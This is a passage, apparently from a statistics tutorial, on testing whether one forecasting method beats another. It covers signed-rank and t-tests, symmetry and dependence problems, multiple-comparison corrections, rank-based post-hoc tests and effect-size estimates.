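For the ten products in the previous section, the signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0098. The calculation assumes that all 1,024 patterns of wins and losses are equally likely when neither method has an advantage. The full null hypothesis is that the paired differences are independent and that each has a distribution symmetric about zero.

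A small p-value is evidence against the whole null hypothesis, which is that the differences in error are independent and symmetric about zero. It may mean that the model is more accurate, which is what the evaluator wants to know. But asymmetric differences, or series that moved together, can also produce a small p-value even when the two methods have the same average error.

### Why equal methods give symmetric differences

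If two methods are interchangeable on a series, a difference of 0.1 between their errors is as likely as a difference of −0.1, because swapping the methods' names only changes the sign. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) prove in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* that when the methods are interchangeable on every independent source of data, an exact test, which lists all the sign patterns, gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, however few sources there are.

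The signed-rank test doesn't require the paired differences to be normally distributed, and they can vary more on some series than on others. Diebold and Lopez (*Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, 1995) see this as the main advantage of rank tests when there are few data.

However, two methods can be equally accurate without being interchangeable. According to Diebold and Lopez, the differences between two methods' losses are symmetric if the losses have the same distribution apart from a shift in level, but this condition is not quite enough for paired errors. Suppose one method has errors of 1, 2 and 3 on three equally common kinds of product, and the other has errors of 2, 3 and 1. Both make the same errors overall, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2, which are not symmetric.

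A complex model and a naive forecast are rarely interchangeable. The model may do slightly better on most series but fail badly on a few, for example by extending a trend that has ended. The evaluator therefore has to examine the differences in their errors before relying on the test.

### Pairing and scale

Both methods must forecast the same values from the same origins. A simple check is to put the forecasts in one table, with a row for each series, origin and target date, and look for gaps. If the model produced no forecast for some series, leaving those series out may favour it, because models tend to fail on difficult data.

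Ignoring the pairing makes a real difference harder to detect, as the rank-sum test on the ten products showed. If each method's errors have variance *s*² across series, and the correlation between the two methods' errors is *r*, the difference between the errors has variance 2*s*²(1 − *r*). A test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated uses 2*s*² instead. With a correlation of 0.9, its standard error is too large by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. *Comparing Forecast Skill* (DelSole and Tippett, 2014) reports that this bias is substantial for typical seasonal climate forecasts, and lists the signed-rank test as one of four suitable alternatives.

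Checking by eye whether the confidence intervals for two scores overlap leads to the same mistake. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, recommend a confidence interval for the difference between the scores instead.

The differences must also be on a comparable scale. To check this, the evaluator can plot the absolute differences against the average level of each series. If the largest differences nearly all belong to the series with the largest values, as the raw RMSE differences did with products F and H, the ranks mostly reflect sales volume.

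Demšar suggests one more way to put differences on a common scale, which is to divide each by the average of the two scores. For a baseline error *b* and a model error *m*, this gives

$$\frac{b-m}{(b+m)/2}=2\tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{b}{m}\right)$$

The right-hand side rises with the log ratio, so both measures put the series in the same order and the signed-rank test gives the same p-value. The new measure stays between −2 and 2, even when one error is zero, which makes it more convenient for a chart or a t-test.

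### The paired t-test

The usual alternative is the *paired t-test*, which compares the average difference with its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average of the *n* differences and *s_d* is their standard deviation. For the NRMSEs of the ten products, *t* is 3.59 and the p-value is 0.006, slightly smaller than the signed-rank test's 0.0098.

If the differences between two models' errors are independent and normally distributed, no other standard test is better than the t-test at detecting an advantage, but the signed-rank test is almost as good. In large samples of normal differences, the signed-rank test needs about 105 series to match a t-test on 100. When the differences have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, it can need far fewer series than the t-test.

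Demšar considers the t-test unsafe for comparisons across data sets, partly because extreme differences inflate the standard deviation. Suppose the model's gain on product I, the largest of the ten, had been 1.60 instead of 0.16. The model's average advantage would triple, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.006 to 0.20. The signed-rank test's p-value would still be 0.0098, because product I already had the highest rank.

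He also objects that the t-test requires normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 data sets. A formal test of normality will seldom detect a problem in a sample that small, so an evaluator can't confirm the assumption when it matters most. The signed-rank test's assumption of symmetry is also hard to check. Ten differences are too few to show whether a distribution is lopsided, so the evaluator has to judge from experience with similar data.

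### Eighteen small gains and two large losses

Suppose a model lowers NRMSE by 0.01 on one series, 0.02 on another, and so on up to 0.18. That makes 18 wins. On two further series it raises NRMSE by 2 and 3. These losses have ranks 19 and 20, so *W*⁻ is 39. With 20 series, the null hypothesis gives a mean of 105 and a variance of 717.5, so

$$z=\frac{39-105}{\sqrt{717.5}}=-2.46$$

and the p-value is about 0.014. The test favours the model.

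The model's NRMSE is nevertheless 0.16 higher than the baseline's on average, because its gains add up to 1.71 and its losses to 5. A paired t-test gives no evidence of a difference in the average (*t* = −0.90, *p* = 0.38).

The ranks don't show how large the losses are. If the model had lost by 20 and 30, *W*⁻ would still be 39, although its average error would be 2.4 higher than the baseline's. If it had lost by only 0.19 and 0.20, *W*⁻ would also be 39, but its average error would be 0.07 lower than the baseline's.

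The rank sum *W*⁺ equals the number of pairs of series, including each series paired with itself, for which the average of the two differences is above zero. In the example, 171 of the 210 pairs favour the model, and the other 39 all include at least one of the two failures. A significant result is therefore evidence that the average difference for two series chosen at random is more likely to favour the model than the baseline.

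The signed-rank test can give a significant result in favour of a model that does not win on most series. Suppose a model wins on 12 of 24 series and loses on the other 12, and every win is larger than every loss. *W*⁻ is then 78, *z* is −2.06 and the p-value is 0.04.

Diebold and Lopez warn that the median of the differences can disagree with the difference between the medians, so a model can have a favourable median difference without having the lower median error. For example, a baseline might have errors of 10, 20 and 30 on three products, and a model 22, 9 and 29. Subtracting the model's errors from the baseline's gives −12, 11 and 1. The median difference of 1 favours the model, but the model's median error is 22 and the baseline's is 20.

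### Typical series or average cost

Whether the 20-series result is misleading depends on the decision. A software company choosing a default method for thousands of customers, each with one series, may want the method that does slightly better for most of them. A retailer that pays for every unit of excess stock needs to compare average or total costs. Two very large errors can cost it more than 18 small improvements save, and the signed-rank test can then favour the more expensive method.

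When the differences are symmetric, their average and median coincide, so the two questions have the same answer. The evaluator should therefore check for symmetry around the centre of the differences rather than around zero, since a consistently better model will have differences centred above zero.

An evaluator can check for symmetry by sorting the differences and averaging the smallest with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. If the distribution is symmetric, all these midpoints will be similar. In the 20-series example, they are −1.41, −0.92 and then 0.085 eight times. The evaluator can see that two series behave differently from the rest and can find out why.

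Taking logarithms often reduces the asymmetry but may not remove it. If the baseline's NRMSE is 1 on all 20 series, the model's ranges from 0.82 to 0.99 on its 18 wins and is 3 and 4 on its two losses. The model's arithmetic mean is 16% higher than the baseline's, while its geometric mean is 3% higher. Even on the log scale, the two losses are far larger than any of the wins.

### False positives in search engine research

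In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Julián Urbano argues that information retrieval researchers should abandon the signed-rank test. These researchers compare two search systems on a fixed set of topics, much as forecasters compare two methods on a panel of series. In surveys of the field's conferences, about a quarter of papers use the signed-rank test and about 65% use the t-test.

Urbano first measured how lopsided the differences are in practice. He collected the results of 1,209 search runs from TREC, a programme of search evaluations, and compared every pair of systems from the same track and year, 53,703 pairs in all. For each pair he computed the *skewness* of the differences across 50 topics, which is zero for a symmetric sample. The absolute skewness was at least 0.5 in about half of the comparisons and at least 1 in about a quarter.

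He then simulated differences with these degrees of skewness and a true average of zero, drew 100,000 samples for each setting, and applied both tests at the 5% level. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result.

| Skewness | Real comparisons with less skewness | t-test, 50 topics | Signed-rank, 50 topics | t-test, 500 topics | Signed-rank, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
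| 0.25 | 25% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 5.8% | 14.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 99% | 7.5% | 31.6% | 5.4% | 99.2% |

When differences are skewed but average zero, a larger sample makes the signed-rank test less reliable and the t-test more reliable. The typical difference in such a distribution is not zero, and the signed-rank test is more likely to detect this as the sample grows. The t-test depends only on the average, whose distribution becomes closer to normal with more data. Heavy tails without skewness caused no such problem: with 50 topics or more, the false positive rate stayed at about 5% for the signed-rank test and at 4.5% or above for the t-test.

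The table may exaggerate the problem for typical comparisons, because some of the skewness in a sample of 50 is due to chance. Even samples of 50 from a normal distribution have a median absolute skewness of about 0.23. But Urbano found that the real differences were much more skewed than samples from symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails, so chance can't explain all of the skewness.

Earlier simulations by Parapar and colleagues had found that the signed-rank test kept to its nominal error rate. Urbano suggests this was probably because the simulations generated both systems' scores from the same model, which made the systems interchangeable and the differences symmetric by construction.

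His case is strong if the goal is to compare averages. He counts every significant result as a false positive because the true averages are equal. But if the goal is to find which method does better on a typical series, many of these results would be correct, because the typical difference in his skewed distributions is not zero.

Skewed scores do not by themselves justify the signed-rank test, though evaluators often choose it for that reason. The test uses the differences between paired scores, which may not be skewed even when the scores are, because both methods usually have large errors on the same difficult series. If the differences are also skewed, the test becomes less suitable for comparing averages. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred it to the t-test because MASE is strongly skewed across a panel. A better defence of their choice is that they ranked methods series by series and wanted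 to know which usually did better.

### A leaderboard on which the signed-rank test did best

Sikder and Pillutla's result was much more favourable to the signed-rank test. They studied GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard that scores each forecasting model on 97 configurations, each combining a data set with a sampling frequency and a horizon. The configurations come from only 28 data sets, and four of these supply eight configurations each.

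They examined all 45 pairs of the top ten entries. For each pair, they resampled the 28 data sets 1,000 times with no true difference between the models, and counted how often several tests gave a significant result at the 5% level. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of each model's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| t-test on all configurations, allowing for correlation within data sets | 15.7% |
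| Wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole data sets | 15.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 16.2% |
| t-test on the 28 data-set averages | 8.4% |
| Exact signed-rank test on the 28 data-set averages | 5.6% |

The four candidates and the rule for passing were fixed before the last test was run. To pass, a candidate needed an average rate between 4% and 6%, with no more than two of the 45 pairs above 7.5% and none above 10%. Only the signed-rank test passed, with a rate of 7.5% for its worst pair. The t-test on all configurations had a rate of 37% for its worst pair.

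The other tests failed mainly because a single data set could dominate them. In 28 of the 45 pairs, one data set accounted for more than half of the estimated variance, most often the solar data, which has eight configurations. In the signed-rank test, the ranks of 28 data sets sum to 406, so no data set can contribute more than about 7% of the total (28/406).

The design did not guarantee the signed-rank test's success. Tests that flip the signs of the 28 averages without ranking them are also exact for interchangeable methods, yet they had false-positive rates of 8.5% to 17.5%. The resampled differences therefore can't have been perfectly symmetric, and the signed-rank test still worked well.

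### How far the two studies conflict

Urbano disagrees with Sikder and Pillutla less than their conclusions suggest. At 50 topics and a skewness of 0.5, Urbano's rate for the signed-rank test is 6.1%, close to the leaderboard's 5.6% with 28 data sets. His very high rates come from hundreds of topics or much more skewed differences.

The differences on the leaderboard may also have been unusually balanced. The top ten entries all select or combine several forecasters, so their errors are likely to be similar. A model and a naive forecast differ much more, so the differences between their errors could be more lopsided.

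Sikder and Pillutla say that the signed-rank test shows whether the typical data set favours one entry, counting each data set once. They do not offer it as a test of the average. With 28 data sets, no test they tried of the leaderboard's own average kept to its nominal error rate. An evaluator who needs to compare average cost on a small panel with a few extreme series may therefore have no reliable test without more data.

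The t-test did well in Urbano's simulations and less well on the leaderboard. These results are compatible because the test works when the sample is large enough that no single series dominates the average. In Urbano's most skewed setting, it gave 9.8% false positives with 50 topics.

The signed-rank test is a good choice for a few dozen series when the differences in error between two models are roughly symmetric. With 1,000 series, even mild asymmetry can produce a tiny p-value, so the evaluator should look at both the mean and the median difference and decide which matters more.

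### When series move together

The tests so far assume independent differences. Dependence between series can distort their results more than asymmetry can, and it is harder to detect because it isn't visible in a list of one difference per series.

Suppose the *n* differences each have variance *s*² and every two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their average contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so

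$$\text{Var}(\bar{d})=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2\right]=\frac{s^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

With 100 series and a correlation of 0.1, the factor in square brackets is 10.9, so the average is as uncertain as the average of about nine independent series (100/10.9). The table gives this equivalent number for other cases.

| Correlation | 20 series | 100 series | 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
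| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Adding series hardly helps once they share a common influence, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent series, where *r* is the correlation between their error differences. With 100 normally distributed differences and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a signed-rank test at the 5% level gives a significant result more than half the time even when there is no real difference.

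Such correlations arise easily when all the series share a test period. In a recession that affects all the products, as in the earlier example, whichever method forecasts lower values will be more accurate on most of them. The test can still show which method did better on products of this kind in that year, but not which will do better next year, because the panel contains only one recession.

If each series has several test months, the evaluator can estimate the dependence between the series. For each month, the evaluator takes the difference between the two methods' squared errors, scaled in the same way for each series, and averages it over all the series. If the series were independent, the variance of this monthly average would be the average variance of the individual series divided by *n*, the number of series. For example, if 100 independent series had an average variance of 4,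 the monthly average would have a variance of 0.04. An actual variance of 0.40 is ten times as large, which implies an average correlation of 9/99, or about 0.09. With only 12 test months this estimate is rough, but it will reveal severe dependence.

### Horizons, origins and related series

Some dependence arises because the evaluator counts each product more than once. Suppose a model beats the baseline on all four products in a panel. The two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. If the evaluator enters forecasts for one, two and three months ahead as separate pairs and the model wins all 12, the p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. But the three results for each product come from the same sales figures, so the extra pairs add little evidence.

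Results from rolling origins shouldn't be treated as independent either. Successive origins share most of their training data and often some of their test months, so a model that forecasts a product well in March will probably forecast it well in April. In Sikder and Pillutla's simulations, a bootstrap that treated correlated configurations of the same data set as independent gave false positives 10% to 35% of the time.

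As with rolling origins, the remedy is to combine the results before testing. *DPAL* (2026), which proposes a way of adapting forecasting models to new financial data, tested its method on eight data sets with five models and three horizons, giving 15 configurations per data set and 120 in all. The evaluators took the log ratio of the new method's squared error to the old one's in each configuration, then averaged the 15 log ratios for each data set. In one of their comparisons, all eight averages favoured the new method. The exact one-sided p-value is then 1/256, or about 0.004, which is convincing without treating the 120 configurations as independent.

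Related series may need grouping too. *BOOM*, another forecasting leaderboard, has 2,554 series. When Sikder and Pillutla treated each series as independent, all nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten differed significantly, but only five did when they grouped the series into 23 domains. On GIFT-Eval, merging related data sets into 19 groups instead of 28 made almost no difference, so those data sets may already have been close to independent.

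Each group should contain series that are likely to share shocks, such as products from one category or measurements from one region. The evaluator should define the groups before seeing the results, average the differences within each, and apply the test to the averages. As with individual pairs, a two-sided test requires at least six groups to reach significance, and considerably more to have a good chance of detecting a modest advantage.

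A test based on few independent groups can detect only large differences. Sikder and Pillutla calculated that two entries on GIFT-Eval must be 6.8 places apart in average rank for a test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time. Neighbours in the top ten were typically only 0.91 places apart, and the leaderboard would need about 48 times as many data sets to separate them.

Grouping can't correct for a choice that affects every series. Sikder and Pillutla ran four pretrained models with the history length from the leaderboard's reference settings, and again with only the latest 512 observations. The shorter history raised the error of two of them, TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, by 15.3%, and error rose in 13 of 14 independent sources. If an evaluator gave a model too short a history by mistake, the signed-rank test would correctly show that the model forecast worse, but the set-up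 would be the cause.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The *Diebold–Mariano test*, published in 1995, compares two forecasts over time within a single series instead of across a panel. Let *dₜ* be the baseline's squared error minus the model's at time *t*, and let *d̄* be its average over *T* periods. The test statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{T}\left(\hat{\gamma}_0+2\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)}}$$

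where *γ̂*₀ is the variance of *dₜ* and *γ̂ₖ* is its estimated covariance with the value *k* periods earlier. In long series with modest autocorrelation, the statistic is approximately standard normal when the methods are equally accurate on average. Evaluators can replace squared error with another measure of loss.

The covariances have the same effect as the correlations between series in a panel. Diebold and Lopez point out that the covariances can matter a great deal even if each is small, because they add up. If *dₜ* has an autocorrelation of 0.1 at each of five lags, the variance of the average doubles, and 60 months contain as much information as 30 independent ones.

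Strong autocorrelation makes the test unreliable. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, find that as autocorrelation grows, the test becomes less able to detect that a forecast is more accurate than a benchmark. Beyond a certain point, it also tends to find differences that don't exist.

The signed-rank test can also compare two forecasts within one series, if the differences over time are independent and symmetric. Errors from forecasts several months ahead are often not independent, because the forecast periods overlap. A three-month forecast made in January and one made in February are both affected by surprises in March and April. As a remedy, Diebold and Lopez describe separating the forecasts into three sets, each containing every third origin. The evaluator tests each set at a level of 0.05/3 and finds a difference if any of the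 three tests is significant. This keeps the overall rate of false positives below 5% but makes real differences harder to detect. With 60 origins, for example, each set has only 20 differences.

The overlap may matter less than it seems, because the same surprise raises both methods' errors, and subtracting one error from the other can cancel part of the effect. The evaluator can check for this by computing the autocorrelation of the differences.

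The Giacomini–White test, described in the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), checks whether the difference in accuracy depends on information available at the time of the forecast. *Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons* extends the Diebold–Mariano approach to several horizons at once and accounts for the correlations between them.

### Tests that use both series and time

When a panel has many periods, a test can use the variation over time without assuming that the series are independent. In *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023) average the differences in squared error over all the series in each period, then apply a Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting single series. A recession that affects every product changes that period's average, so the test accounts for this shared influence.

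Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, propose tests for the whole panel and for groups of series within it. Some assume the series are independent, while others allow for strong dependence.

Qu and colleagues simulated series that violate that independence assumption by dividing them into five groups, each with its own common influence. Akgun and colleagues' whole-panel test for independent series typically gave more than 40% false positives with 50 series and more than 70% with 100. Extending the data to 1,000 periods did not reduce these rates. The version of the test that allows for dependence gave about 10% false positives with 50 periods and about 6% with 1,000.

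Akgun and colleagues report that that version worked very well in short samples in their own simulations. But Qu and colleagues found that it gave about 25% false positives with 50 periods when forecast errors were highly persistent.

Qu and colleagues got better results by dividing the test period into blocks, averaging the differences over all the series in each block, and applying an ordinary t-test to the block averages. This gave close to 5% false positives in nearly all their simulations, including those with shared influences. The method needs many series and roughly independent blocks, but works with very few blocks.

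For example, a retailer might test a model on 500 products for a year and forecast each quarter from its own origin. Suppose the model's average advantage is 0.08, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.04 in the four quarters. The mean is 0.07 and its standard error is 0.016, which gives *t* = 4.43 and, with three degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.02. A signed-rank test on the 500 products would probably give a far smaller p-value, but it would treat the products as independent even though they shared the same conditions in each quarter.

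Comparing forecasts in blocks can also show when one forecaster was better. Qu and colleagues compared International Monetary Fund forecasts with private-sector forecasts collected by Consensus Economics for many countries from 1990 to 2019. They mostly found no significant difference for economic growth, except at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, when the Fund was more accurate. The Fund's forecasts of current-year inflation were significantly more accurate overall, mainly because of its forecasts for countries outside the advanced economies.

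## Comparing several models and reporting the size of the difference

The ten-product comparison had one model and one baseline. Most evaluators have several models to try, and each extra test adds another chance of getting a significant result by luck. Suppose three models are exactly as good as the baseline, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

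| Comparison | Tests | Chance of at least one false positive | 0.05 divided by the number of tests | Fewest series that can give so small a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models with a baseline | 3 | 14% | 0.0167 | 7 |
| All pairs of 4 methods | 6 | 26% | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 9 models with a baseline | 9 | 37% | 0.0056 | 9 |
| All pairs of 10 methods | 45 | 90% | 0.0011 | 11 |

In practice the models forecast the same series and are often compared with the same baseline, so the tests are not independent and the true chance is usually lower. The last column is for a two-sided signed-rank test when one method wins on every series.

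### Holm's correction

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps it at or below 5% by counting a result as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05 divided by the number of tests. *Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee but detects more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is no higher than that, the evaluator compares the next with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

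Demšar gives an example using the decision-tree program mentioned earlier. He compares three tuned versions with the standard version, the baseline, on 14 data sets.

| Version | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Minimum leaf size tuned | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Yes |
| Confidence setting tuned | 0.607 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | No |

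The Bonferroni correction would have used 0.0167 for all three versions and missed the one with a p-value of 0.019.

Holm's method can safely relax the threshold because it does so only after a significant result. Suppose *m*₀ of the models are truly no different from the baseline. When the method reaches the first of them, at least *m*₀ tests are left, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. The chance that any of their *m*₀ p-values is that small is at most *m*₀ × 0.05/*m*₀ = 0.05, even if the tests are correlated.

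An evaluator who only wants to know which models beat the baseline should compare each model only with the baseline. With *k* methods, including the baseline, this takes *k* − 1 tests, while comparing all pairs takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2. For Demšar's four versions, comparing all pairs would take six tests and set the first threshold at 0.0083, and none of the three p-values in the table would pass.

The count of tests must include every model the evaluator tried, including those left out of the final paper. For example, someone who tries nine versions of a network and reports only the best has run nine tests.

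### The Friedman test and Nemenyi intervals

Many studies begin with a single test of all the methods together, such as the Friedman test introduced earlier, which compares average ranks. If *k* methods are equally good on *n* series, all their average ranks should be close to (*k* + 1)/2. With R̄ⱼ as the average rank of method *j*, the statistic is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{R}_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

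In Demšar's example, the four versions have average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, where 1 is best. The statistic is 9.28 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the versions are probably not all equal.

The *Nemenyi test* then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the *critical difference*

$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

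where *q* allows for the number of pairs and is 2.569 for four methods at the 5% level. Authors usually plot each average rank with an interval of half a critical difference on either side, so two methods differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap. For Demšar's data the critical difference is 1.25, but the best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart. The Friedman test finds a difference somewhere among the four, and the Nemenyi test is too weak to locate it.

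A method's interval can overlap those of two methods that differ significantly from each other, so overlap doesn't show that methods are equally accurate. Open Forecasting's *Accuracy of forecasting methods* simulates the scaled errors of four methods on 100 series. Method 2 was significantly worse than methods 1 and 3, but the interval for method 4 overlapped with all the others. Method 4 can't be equal to both the better methods and the worse one, but there were too few series to show which it differed from. In the simulation, its true average error was lower than method 2's.

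The post describes the comparison as one between median errors, which is not quite right. In the previous section's three-product example, the model had the better average rank because it won on two products, but it also had the higher median error.

A significant Friedman test may not show whether any model beats the baseline. *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* reports a significant overall difference between models and gives the best average rank to PatchTST, a neural network. But the ranking leaves out the seasonal naive forecast, which PatchTST beat on only 772 of the 1,584 series (49%), and Prophet, a statistical forecasting program that PatchTST beat on just 93. On three-day forecasts of volatile crypto tokens, PatchTST's median error was 14% and Prophet's was 0.4%, which is so low that it should have prompted a check for a data leak.

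### When other entrants decide the result

A method's average rank and the result of the Nemenyi test both depend on which other methods are compared. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows this with five imaginary methods on 20 data sets. The scores are accuracy percentages, and the most accurate method on each data set gets rank 5.

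| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data sets 1–10 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Accuracy on data sets 11–20 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Average rank | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Methods A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten data sets, so the t-test, the signed-rank test and the sign test all give a p-value of 1. But when C, D and E are added to the comparison, the average ranks of A and B are 1.5 apart. This exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so A and B now differ significantly. This happens because C, D and E all rank between A and B when B wins, which puts A four ranks behind. When A wins, none of them rank between the two, so B is only one rank behind.

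Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 data sets, method B was better than method A, and three other methods were far better than both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, but the test on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. With five methods, the average-rank test assumes five times as much variance in the difference between two average ranks as it would with two, although the three strong methods never ranked between A and B.

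The same thing happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on 54 data sets, each time alongside two others from a pool of five. The two classifiers differed significantly with seven of the ten possible pairs of others. An author could exploit this by entering several weakened versions of a new model. When the new model beats a competitor, its weakened versions often do too, which pushes the competitor further down the ranking.

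They recommend testing each pair with the signed-rank test, or with the sign test if the differences are not symmetric, and then correcting for the number of tests. On the 54 data sets, the signed-rank p-value for the two classifiers is 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are compared. On Demšar's published scores, the signed-rank test gives p-values of about 0.007, 0.012 and 0.9 for the three tuned versions. Holm's correction accepts the same two versions as before, and this time the Bonferroni correction would too.

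Pairwise tests do not fully remove the problem, because Holm's thresholds depend on the other p-values. Suppose the test between two methods gives a p-value of 0.03. If the other two tests in the study give 0.001 and 0.002, Holm compares 0.03 with 0.05 and the difference is significant. If they give 0.2 and 0.4, Holm compares it with 0.0167 and the difference is not significant. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found such a case among time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. Replacing one weak competitor with another reversed the order of two leading methods by average rank and made the difference between them significant.

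Their solution is a matrix that shows each pair's results separately and puts more weight on descriptive statistics than on tests. This is a good way to present many methods, but an evaluator who drops the correction again has a 90% chance of a false positive with ten equal methods. An evaluator who lists the comparisons before running them can keep the correction and remove most opportunities for manipulation.

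### Significance is not size

If a model wins on a share *w* of *n* independent series, the sign test's statistic is approximately

$$z=\frac{nw-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}=(2w-1)\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 series and a win rate of 51.5%, *z* is 0.03 × 100 = 3 and the p-value is 0.003. That is strong evidence of an advantage, but the baseline would still be more accurate on 48.5% of the series. A significant result requires a win rate of 61% with 100 series, about 53% with 1,000 and about 51% with 10,000.

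The signed-rank test has the same property. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers with a trivial difference in accuracy. With 50 data sets, the test found a significant difference in about 25% of the simulations. The classifiers did differ, so these were not strictly false positives, but the difference was too small to justify preferring one to the other.

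Very different results can also have the same p-value. *Time for a change* compares two classifiers repeatedly on each of many data sets. On two of these, the p-value was about 0.001, but the differences in accuracy spanned 35 percentage points on one and 7 on the other.

### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The *Hodges–Lehmann estimate* measures the size of the advantage in a way that matches the signed-rank test. The evaluator averages every possible pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and takes the median of these averages. The ten products give 55 averages, and the median, which is the 28th in order, is 0.07. The model's typical advantage is therefore 0.07 in NRMSE, or 7% of average monthly sales.

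Because the rank sums count these same averages, the averages also give a confidence interval. Subtracting *c* from every difference and repeating the test shows whether the data are compatible with an advantage of *c*. With ten series, a rank sum of 8 or less is significant at the 5% level, so the interval runs from the ninth smallest average to the ninth largest, which here is 0.025 to 0.12. The model's advantage could be less than half or almost twice the estimate.

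An evaluator who prefers percentages can do the same with log ratios. For the ten products, the estimate is 0.183, which corresponds to a relative RMSE of 0.83. The model's error is typically 17% lower than the baseline's, with an interval from 4% to 23%. Like the test, these intervals assume that the series are independent and the differences symmetric.

Other summaries are easier to explain to a manager. The win rate is 80%, but with only ten products its 95% interval is 44% to 97%. The median relative RMSE is 0.82, meaning that the model's error is at least 18% lower on half of the products. *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is 1.1. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, but *d* depends on how much the gains vary as well as on their size, so a model that reduces every error by almost exactly 0.1% has a very large *d* despite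 having little practical value.

### Armstrong's case against significance tests

Some forecasters would report these summaries without the test. Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argues that researchers should never use significance tests to report findings, even when they do the tests correctly. Of 12 papers he checked in one issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 11 used them. He objects that reviewers and readers misinterpret the results, that journals are reluctant to publish results that are not significant, and that the null hypothesis is often one nobody believes. For instance, forecasters already know that car prices affect car sales, and need to know by how much.

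Armstrong's main example is a dispute over the M3 competition. Its organisers had reported that averaging the forecasts of three methods gave an error 4.7% below that of the typical method of the three. Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler re-analysed the results in 2005 and wrote that the superiority of the combination "has not been proven". Armstrong points out that they had tested whether the average beat all three methods, including the best one. Forecasters rarely know in advance which method will be best, so the comparison with the typical method is more useful. He lists 30 earlier comparisons of that kind, in which averaging always reduced the error. The reductions ranged from 3.4% to 24.2%, with an average of 12.5%.

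Armstrong is right about combining forecasts, but the example shows the harm of testing the wrong hypothesis more than the harm of testing itself. His own figures also need some measure of uncertainty. The 12.5% figure weights a comparison based on six forecasts and one based on 6,560 equally, and an 18% gain on six forecasts could easily be luck.

The journal published commentaries by Keith Ord, Herman Stekler and Paul Goodwin, according to Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*. Armstrong's reply, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), notes that all three agreed researchers often misuse the tests and readers misunderstand them. Two of the three rejected his larger claim that the tests are unnecessary even when used properly.

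The papers disagree less in practice than their titles suggest, because Armstrong recommends confidence intervals. If a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the corresponding test is significant at the 5% level, so the interval also gives the test result.

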